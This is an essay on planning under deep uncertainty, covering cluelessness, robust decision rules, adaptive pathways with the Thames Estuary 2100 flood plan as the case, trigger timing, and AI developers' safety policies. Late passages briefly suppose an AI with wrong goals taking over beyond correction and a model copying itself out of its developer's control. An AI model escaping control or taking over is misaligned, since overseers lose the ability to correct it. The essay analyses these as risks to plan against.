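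Nobody has yet seen the long-run results of policies that planners chose in this way, so Mogensen and Thorstad think the case for it has to rest on intuitions about what makes a choice reasonable. Lempert has described Robust Decision Making as a way to frame problems and show people the trade-offs, without telling them what to choose. This answers part of the criticism, but analysts who use it only to frame problems still have to assume something about good decisions when they choose which results to highlight.

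### Effects that nobody can foresee

All four rules take the numbers in the table as given. But an intervention will also have effects over centuries that no model includes, and these could easily be larger than the effects the models do include. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A small delay is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, lives a different life and affects many other people. The difference between the two children's lives probably matters far more than the help did.

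Such effects don't fade with time, because the number of people affected keeps growing. They also don't cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract one unit of value with equal chance, the total is on average about 80 units away from zero, and this distance grows with the number of effects. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

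She argues that this is less serious for expected value. The delay might produce a saint instead of a tyrant, or a tyrant instead of a saint, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely. The two possibilities then cancel out in the expected value, leaving only the foreseeable effects.

This argument relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give possibilities equal probabilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. The philosopher James Lenman rejects the principle, and it can give different probabilities depending on how the possibilities are divided. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know is that its cover has a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", red gets a probability of one half. If they are red, blue, green and so on, red gets a much lower one. Greaves replies that people can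 usually see which division is natural in cases like this, and she thinks the principle is far less problematic than its critics suppose.

Greaves accepts that a harder problem remains, which she calls complex cluelessness. In these cases, a planner has specific reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects but can't tell how they balance. A research ban, for example, might teach countries to cooperate on other dangers, but it might also create an enforcement agency that a future dictator could use. The reasons on each side aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

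Suppose the long-run effects of X are worth as much as gaining or losing up to 15 percentage points of safety, and those of Z can be ignored. If the effects are of the simple kind, they average out at zero, and X still leads Z by 74 to 65. If they are complex, and any average from −15 to +15 fits the evidence, X's score could be anywhere from 59 to 89. The planner then can't say whether X is better than Z, because a loss of nine points would make them equal and she doesn't know whether the long-run effects are better or worse than that.

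Supporters of expected value can answer that a decision-maker still has to choose. Doing nothing will also have unforeseeable effects, so cluelessness is no argument for inaction. She might as well use her best guess, even if she has little confidence in it. But two equally careful people could then make different guesses and choose different policies, and neither could show the other to be wrong.

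Robust satisficing does a little better in this example. With a threshold of 55, X passes across the whole range from 59 to 89, so she knows it is acceptable, but not whether it is the best. But that conclusion depends on the limits of −15 and +15. If she is clueless about the next thousand years, she has no good way to set those limits, and neither rule helps her much.

### Which assumptions get into the table

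Critics can also object that robustness depends on which assumptions someone chose to test, as the lamps' failure count did. Maximin is the easiest rule to manipulate in this way. Suppose a fifth assumption set, E, is added, in which the next pandemic spreads through insects and X, Y and Z have 30%, 10% and 25% chances of success. Y's worst result falls to 10% and Z's falls from 40% to 25%, while X's stays at 20%. Z therefore wins instead of Y, even if everyone thinks E has only one chance in a thousand of being true. At that probability, E would change each expected value by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

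Counting has a different problem. As in the puzzle about the book, the winner can depend on how the analyst divides the cases, even when she has learned nothing new about pandemics. At a threshold of 75, X passes only in A and Z passes only in B, so they tie. If she splits A into a version with strict inspectors and a version with lenient ones, and X passes in both, X wins by two to one. If she splits B instead, and Z passes in both versions, Z wins by two to one.

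Someone who assigns probabilities avoids this by dividing A's 70% between the two versions, which leaves the expected values unchanged. With equal weights, splitting a set can change the ranking. The plain averages across the four sets are 50 for X, 56.25 for Y and 57.5 for Z. If the analyst splits A into three versions with the same results, A counts for half of the total, and X overtakes Z by 63.3 to 61.7.

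The best reply to the critics is that expected value calculations also need a list of possibilities, and leaving E off that list amounts to giving it a probability of zero. People who use Robust Decision Making at least ask participants what is missing, and when someone proposes E, the others can argue in public about whether to add it to the list.

One argument for choosing an intervention that does acceptably in every known future is that it may also tend to avoid catastrophe in futures nobody has imagined. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this argument but aren't sure they accept it. It is more convincing if the known futures are very different from one another. Y reaches 50% in all of A to D, but if all four assume an airborne virus, those results are almost no evidence of how Y would do in E.

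## Plans that change when an assumption fails

A planner could start with the mixture Z, find out which of the assumption sets A to D is true, and then use the policy that works best under it. That is the research ban X under A, Z under B, and the general defences Y under C and D. If the four sets are equally likely, this raises her chance of avoiding the pandemic to as much as 67.5%, compared with 57.5% if she keeps Z throughout.

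She gets the full gain only if she learns the truth before a pandemic starts and can still switch plans. Governments take years to negotiate a ban, and somebody has to build factories for air filters. So she has to decide in advance what to watch and what to prepare.

### Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions

In Dewar's assumption-based planning, planners identify each assumption that the plan depends on and that might fail. The ban, for example, depends on governments complying. For each such assumption, planners choose warning signs to watch for (signposts), actions to help keep it true (shaping actions) and actions to prepare for its failure (hedging actions).

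A signpost is an observable sign that the assumption is failing, such as three governments refusing to admit inspectors within a year. A shaping action makes the failure less likely, such as offering cheap vaccines to countries that comply. A hedging action prepares for the failure. For example, the planner might pay a factory to stay ready to make air filters, so that she can switch to Y quickly if the ban collapses.

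"Growing distrust between countries" would be a poor signpost because people could argue for years about whether it had happened. A good signpost has a number, someone who measures it and someone who must then act. A hedge, such as an idle factory, costs money even while the assumption holds, so after a few quiet years it looks like an easy thing to cut.

### Tipping points and maps of routes

*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways*, a 2013 paper by Marjolijn Haasnoot and three co-authors, combines this kind of planning with a way of mapping future choices. The method relies on tipping points, which are the conditions under which an action stops meeting its objectives. These need not involve a sudden change in nature.

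Suppose a sea wall protects a town until the sea has risen by another 50 cm. The wall will protect the town for 125 years if the sea rises by 4 mm a year, but for only about 42 years if it rises by 12 mm a year. Two experts who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on the 50 cm limit, and the town can measure how close the sea is to reaching it.

Planners first set objectives and work out when the current policy would stop meeting them, which is its tipping point. They find the tipping point of each possible action too, then draw the actions as lines on a diagram like a metro map. Each line ends at the action's tipping point, and stations show where people could switch to another action. Planners use the map to choose a first action, the steps needed now to keep other actions possible, and the signposts they would use to decide when to switch.

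The map helps planners notice early choices that rule out later options. If the wall fails at 50 cm and the only good site for a movable barrier is a marsh outside the town, a council that allows houses on the marsh rules out the barrier decades before anyone needs it.

A map like this is easy to draw when one thing, such as sea level, determines most of the tipping points, but much harder when an action's useful life depends on several things at once. Evidence from actual use is also scarce. *Adaptive planning for pathways through uncertainty*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, cites a 2021 review that found only 37 case studies of methods for planning under deep uncertainty. Only about 20% of them reported what planners had done, while the rest described what planners could do.

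### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has one of the few long-running plans of this kind. North Sea storms can push a surge of water up the Thames, and a surge in 1953 killed many people along the estuary. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, opened in the early 1980s. Its designers expected it to give the intended protection until 2030. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan for the rest of the century.

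Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, describe how the planners began with the defences instead of a climate forecast. They worked out how much extra water would defeat each part of the system, listed measures that could cope with it, and arranged the measures into routes. Only then did they compare costs and benefits. (Reeder worked for the Environment Agency, so this is an insider's account.)

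The most likely rise in extreme water levels by 2100 was 90 cm. For a worst case, the planners first used 4.2 metres and later lowered it to 2.7 metres. This change did not affect the near-term recommendations, because every route started with maintaining and raising the existing defences. None of the routes covers a sea-level rise of five metres. At that level, London would be difficult to protect in its current form, and people might have to leave some areas.

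The thresholds below come from the London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), and the current deadlines come from the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. A "1-in-1,000 level" is a water level with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year, measured in metres above the zero point on British maps.

| Measure | Threshold it has to precede | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline now |
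| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier by 0.3–0.6 m | 1-in-1,000 level at Southend passes 5.24 m | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise walls upstream by 0.5 m | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2065 | 2050 |
| Improve or replace the barrier, and raise downstream walls by another 1–1.5 m | 1-in-1,000 level at the barrier passes 6.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream walls by another 0.5 m | Barrier again closes 50 times a year on average | 2100 | 2090 |

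Closures are limited because staff need time to maintain the gates. As the sea rises, they have to shut the barrier for ordinary high tides as well as storms. Higher walls upstream let them leave it open more often. The limit of 50 is partly a judgement, and a timetable in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* uses 70.

The agency keeps the planned wall heights but changes the construction dates. If the sea rises faster than expected, builders have to raise the walls sooner.

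### What the first full review changed

The Environment Agency checks the indicators for its Thames Estuary plan every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to *Taking an adaptive approach*. The indicators include sea level, the condition of the flood walls and the number of people at risk. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the monitoring report for the first full review, found that the sea at Southend rose by about 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018, close to what the original plan had projected.

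The agency brought the first upstream deadline forward by 15 years, although that signpost alone would not have prompted a change. It did so because it had adopted a higher projection for future sea levels and found that ordinary spring tides, its baseline for measuring change, were already higher than it had thought. London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) also mentions more frequent use of the barrier.

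The other main changes give the planners more time. Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moves the deadline for choosing the barrier's successor from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. It also raises the time allowed for planning the downstream walls from five years to between 10 and 15. A plan of this kind can therefore fail even if the danger grows exactly as predicted, because people take longer to respond than they expected.

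In 2012 the agency favoured either improving the present barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, further downstream. The review also found that the options' costs and benefits were much closer than the agency had thought, so all of them stay open until 2040. They include storing flood water on marshes and building a barrier with locks. The agency can't justify a barrier with locks yet but expects London to need one by 2120.

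To keep its options open, the agency needs rights to land for all of them until it chooses one, in a part of the country where demand for land is very high. It has marked out 4 km² at Long Reach and 7 km² at Gravesend Reach, and still has to narrow these areas down. Reserving the land is a hedging action, and much of it will turn out to be unnecessary.

Some people think 2040 is too late. The hydrologist Hannah Cloke criticises a "wait-and-see attitude" in *Before the flood*, a press article on e-mc2.gr, and points out that it took 31 years after the 1953 flood to build the first barrier. Another expert in the article is fairly confident that the barrier can last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency closes it less often and raises the walls.

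A newer report is more worrying but less reliable. 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений* is a Russian summary of a Financial Times story in which unnamed officials say that heavy use has worn the barrier and disrupted repairs. They expect 50 closures a year by 2035, and the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The headline says London has already decided to build a new barrier early, which goes further than the story. If the officials are right and a replacement takes thirty years, London would need to choose one between 2020 and 2030.

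### How early the trigger has to be

A trigger is the value of a signpost at which people must start to act. The gap between the trigger and the dangerous level has to match how much the signpost will change while they respond. The Environment Agency allows 30 years between choosing a new barrier and operating it. At 3.6 mm a year, the sea rises 11 cm in that time, so the trigger should be 11 cm below the dangerous level.

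But the agency now plans for a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. About 10 cm of that had happened by 2018, so the rest would average almost 13 mm a year. At that rate, the trigger should be 38 cm below the threshold. If the agency had set it only 11 cm below, the water would reach the threshold about eight years after the trigger, nearly 22 years before the new barrier was ready.

Dangers that double are much harder to handle. If a danger doubles every D months and the response takes L months, the trigger has to be at this fraction of the dangerous level:

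2^(−L/D)

If the danger doubles every four months and the response takes twelve months, the danger grows eightfold during the response. The trigger therefore has to be set at one eighth of the dangerous level.

| Danger doubles every | Response takes 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 13% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 4 months | 35% | 13% | 4.4% |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% | 13% |
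| 12 months | 71% | 50% | 35% |

The response time has to include the time it takes to notice the danger and decide what to do. If officials test only every six months, the danger might pass the trigger the day after a test, so they should plan for 18 months instead of 12. The trigger then drops from 13% to 4.4%. A five-year review like London's would be too infrequent, because a danger that doubles every four months grows more than 30,000-fold in five years.

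Small errors in the doubling time also matter. Suppose officials set the trigger at one eighth of the dangerous level, but the danger doubles every three months. It reaches the dangerous level after nine months and is twice as high three months later, when the response is ready. The time available to respond can also shrink during the wait, as it did in Gan's model of a joint pause, where growing compute let a cheater catch up faster.

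An early trigger is hard to defend in public because at one eighth of the dangerous level, nobody has been hurt, and half of the total danger will appear in the last four months. Hedging can shorten the response. If officials have already written the rules, trained the staff and bought the equipment, and can therefore respond in four months instead of twelve, they can wait until the danger reaches half the dangerous level.

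### Hidden signals and false alarms

The number of times the Thames Barrier closes each year is a noisy signpost. Staff closed it 50 times in the year from mid-2013, which matches the limit in the plan. Only two other years up to 2020 had more than ten closures, and the Environment Agency has found no statistically significant increase. An official who treated the 2013 count as a trigger would have ordered higher walls at once.

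The plan uses an average, which prevents this mistake but is slow to react. If closures suddenly rose from five a year to 60 and stayed there, a ten-year average would not pass 50 until the ninth year. The agency avoids some of this delay by projecting closures from sea level, which varies less, but then it relies on the projection being right.

Other signals are hidden deliberately. A government with a secret weapons programme won't report its progress, and a company may keep its best system for internal use. If inspectors can see only half of the danger, the plan's trigger has to be set at half the usual reading, but they may not know they are seeing only half.

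Lower triggers also cause more false alarms. An alarm with a 5% chance of sounding falsely each year has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in twenty years. Such an alarm may still be useful. If a response costs 5 units and prevents a loss of 100, responding breaks even when 19 out of 20 alarms are false. But after ten false alarms, people may no longer be willing to respond.

Several triggers with different responses are usually better than one. If a danger doubles every four months, officials could wait until it reaches one eighth of the dangerous level, then spend eight months on designs and permits, which cost little and are easy to abandon. By then the danger would be at half the dangerous level, and they could begin four months of expensive construction with much better evidence. The Thames plan follows a similar order, with land first, then a decision, then building.

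A plan that can change works only if people can stop after the cheap steps, and some choices can't be reversed. For instance, in Growiec and Prettner's account, nobody can correct an AI with the wrong goals once it has taken over. A signpost that appears after the takeover is useless, however accurate it is, so the plan has to prevent the first failure instead of learning from it. The opposite risk is that officials respond to a false alarm by building something they can't take down, such as a surveillance system.

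### AI developers' safety policies

Several AI companies have published policies that work partly like this. A company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level. The test results are the signposts, and the promised safeguards are the response. Anthropic calls its levels AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" thresholds, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels.

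*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, by Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam, credits AI companies with setting clear triggers and naming who makes the decisions. But it argues that their policies concentrate on preventing harm and include too little about what happens when prevention fails. Each company watches its own models and treats each type of danger separately. Mengesha asks what anyone would do about a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, or about a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems. The companies have no agreed vocabulary for such events and don't know how the others would respond.

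Other fields prepare by agreeing on rules in advance. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. Nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents, so they don't have to argue about definitions during an emergency.

Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. The registry would describe a set of possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for what they would do, at what point and with what resources. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and the participants would rehearse them. A company could also deposit money that it would lose if it failed to act at the point it had set in its plan.

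Nobody has tried this for AI, so the argument rests mainly on comparisons with other fields. Mengesha admits that companies might file impressive plans they don't intend to follow, or treat filing as a substitute for preparation. The registry could still expose some problems early, such as two companies both planning to move their work to the same cloud provider in an emergency.

### The pledge to pause

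Mengesha describes the policies as containing firm commitments to halt, and cites Anthropic's September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy as a source. In version 3.0 of that policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

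According to Semafor's headline, the reason was to avoid slower development. Such a clause could also improve safety, because if a careful company stops while its rivals continue, companies with weaker safeguards may soon have the most advanced systems. Gan's model partly supports this argument, since a leader that paused alone benefited only until the follower caught up.

Transformer called its article "The end of voluntary pauses". An obvious objection to the new condition is that it removes the pause when companies are closest together, which is also when each has the most reason to cut corners. Mengesha made a similar complaint about an earlier provision, which let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards. He calls the provision conditional and transparent, as a good trigger should be, but says it relaxes a commitment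 without limiting the harm.

Comparing the two plans helps to distinguish learning from giving in to pressure. The Environment Agency changed its dates because of new measurements and kept the required heights the same. Anthropic changed what it would do when its safeguards were inadequate. That could be a reasonable revision, since a rival's progress is evidence about how much good a pause would do. But outsiders have trouble distinguishing it from abandoning a promise that had become hard to keep, especially when the company writes the policy, judges whether it has met it and can rewrite it.

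### Triggers that depend on rivals

A company gives up little by promising to pause while its rivals are far behind or expect to stop too. But a rival may well speed up when the company pauses, whereas building a flood wall in London doesn't make the sea rise faster. If a plan assumes that others will stop, it needs a separate signpost to track whether they are still willing to.

Suppose each of five companies will pause only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the other four will too. If each company thinks every rival has an independent 85% chance of pausing, it will put the chance that all four pause at 52%, so no company will pause. If published plans and deposits raised the 85% to 95%, the chance that all four pause would rise to 81%, and all five companies would pause. The danger and each company's test of its own models are the same in both cases. This is the best argument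 for something like Mengesha's registry, though the registry would make companies less likely to pause if the plans showed that most of them didn't intend to.

Making a pause conditional on having a lead can prevent anyone from pausing. If three companies are within two months of each other and each requires a six-month lead, none will pause, however dangerous their models become. They also may not know who is ahead, because competition gives them reasons to hide what their systems can do.

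A company with neither adequate safeguards nor a lead over its rivals has no next step in its plan, so it needs to prepare one well before it reaches this point. It could keep the model away from customers, share its safety research with rivals, or ask governments to impose the same limit on everyone. Government limits would probably take the longest to arrange, so the trigger for requesting them should come first.
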